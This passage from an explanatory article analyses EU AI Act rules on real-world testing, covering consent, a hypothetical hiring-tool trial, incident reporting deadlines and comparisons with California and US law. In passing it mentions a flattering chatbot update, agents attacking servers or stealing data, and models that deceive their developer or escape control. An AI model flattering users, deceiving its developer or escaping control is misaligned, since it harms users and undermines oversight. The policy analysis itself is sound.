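Article 61, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, sets out what a company must tell people before they agree. Mishcon de Reya's *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the list:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
- how the test will work and how long each person will take part
- the right to refuse or withdraw without suffering for it
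- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard an output
- the test's identification number and a contact address.

The company must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. A box that users tick when they open an account would not meet this standard.

The list mentions "possible inconvenience" but not risk of harm, whereas the US rules on human research require a description of reasonably foreseeable risks. A European authority could insist on such a description, and consent would hardly be informed if participants weren't told of a known danger, but the text should have made the requirement explicit.

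Police do not need consent when asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee in advance that a system whose faults are still unknown will have no negative effect.

The consent requirement also covers only "subjects", which the Act defines as people who take part in the test. A pedestrian near a test car or the owner of a server that an agent attacks may not count as a subject. If they do not, the tester does not need their consent, but they can still claim damages, and serious harm to them must still be reported.

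### A chatbot update and a hiring tool

Article 60 does not cover an A/B test of an ordinary chatbot, for two reasons. A general chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the article applies only to tests that take place before a system reaches the market. OpenAI's test of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would therefore have needed no testing plan, approval or individual consent under these rules. The Reddit bots and Facebook's news feed experiment would also have fallen outside Article 60, because neither involved a listed high-risk use.

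Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants, and an employer agrees to try it on 2,000 people over three months. Hiring is on the list, so Article 60 applies. The start-up writes a plan, submits it to the national authority, registers the test and signs an agreement with the employer about who is responsible for what. It then asks each applicant for consent.

If 60% of 2,000 applicants agree to take part and half of those get the new tool, each group has 600 people. Suppose 10% of applicants are wrongly rejected without the new tool. By the usual formula, a test of that size could reliably detect an increase only if the new tool raised the rate above 15%. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse. Requiring consent therefore weakens the evidence, but this is reasonable when the test could keep someone from getting a job.

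Applicants may agree only because they fear that a refusal will count against them. The employer could reduce this pressure by having someone outside the hiring team collect their answers. The outcome is also hard to reverse, since changing a score does little good once someone else has the job. The employer could have a recruiter review every rejection before it goes out, but human review is an imperfect safeguard. The Nairobi clinicians, for example, adopted more than half of the AI assistant's harmful recommendations.

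Once the hiring tool is on the market, Article 60 no longer applies. The start-up could then compare routine updates in A/B tests without asking applicants for this kind of consent. It would still have other duties, such as monitoring the system and having it assessed again after a substantial modification. Most live tests that software companies run are comparisons of this sort, so the consent rules do not cover them, even in a high-risk field.

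### Stricter for a test than for a launch

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But the amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For 16 months, a company that formally tests a hiring tool needs each applicant's consent, while a company that sells the same tool to employers does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Data-protection and discrimination law still apply to both. A tool that reaches the market before December 2027 can remain exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

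Meyer and colleagues criticized people for holding tests to a stricter standard than untested policies. European law now temporarily does the same, because its rules for real-world testing apply before its rules for launches. The delay has a practical justification, since the technical standards that companies need are late, but it gives companies a reason to launch early instead of testing carefully. Lawmakers could have avoided this by applying a few basic duties, such as incident reporting and human review, to launches from the date the testing rules took effect.

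### Duties to report incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full definition. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool would count even if nobody was physically hurt.

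A company normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most widespread incidents or those affecting critical infrastructure. Most reports go to national authorities, but under the amendments, the European Commission's AI Office receives those about certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

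These deadlines limit the time between discovering harm and reporting it, but not the time it takes to discover it. Anthropic took at least 85 days to notice the earliest of its first three break-ins. A 15-day deadline that began on the day of discovery would have brought the total to 100 days.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty does not depend on Article 60, so it could apply if a chatbot's A/B test contributed to a death. The company would first have to connect the death to the chatbot, which is difficult when a crisis develops over months of private conversations.

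California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident is narrower than the European one. It mainly covers catastrophic harm, stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A test in which an agent steals a company's data but injures nobody might not qualify, and a biased hiring tool or a flattering chatbot normally would not.

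US federal law gives participants in company tests little protection. The Common Rule, the main regulation on human research, covers studies that federal agencies carry out or pay for, and many universities apply it more widely. It normally requires an ethics board's review and informed consent, although the board can waive consent for some low-risk studies. The rule usually does not cover a company that uses its own money to improve its chatbot. Separate regulations cover trials of drugs and medical devices.

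The European and American protections do not cover an A/B test of a general chatbot, because the European ones depend on what the system is for and the American ones depend largely on who funds the research.

### Early use and criticism

No company or authority appears to have announced an approved Article 60 test by early December 2026. This doesn't prove there have been none. The rules are only four months old, and only the authorities can see database entries about these tests unless the company agrees to make them public. Companies also have little reason to apply while they can still launch without meeting the high-risk requirements.

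Even a public entry would contain little information about harm. Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the required details, which cover the company, the system, a summary of the test plan and whether the test was suspended or ended early. They do not include the number of participants harmed. The company must tell the authority the final outcome, but Article 60 does not require either to publish it.

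Lawyers who advise companies have complained mainly about complexity and narrow coverage. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* describes regulatory sandboxes as potentially very complex and challenging for companies. Article 60 offered a simpler route, but at first only for sensitive uses such as hiring, so a maker of AI medical devices could not use it. The 2026 amendments removed that restriction and let companies testing within a sandbox put everything into one plan.

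Civil-society groups have concentrated on the wider package of digital reforms. In November 2025 more than 120 of them, together with trade unions, opposed the Commission's proposals as a historic rollback of digital rights. Their concern applies to Article 60 in at least one respect, because a test counts as approved if an overworked authority fails to answer within 30 days. A new drug trial would rarely begin without an ethics committee's explicit approval. Article 60 keeps any ethical review that other laws require, but it does not itself require one for a hiring tool.
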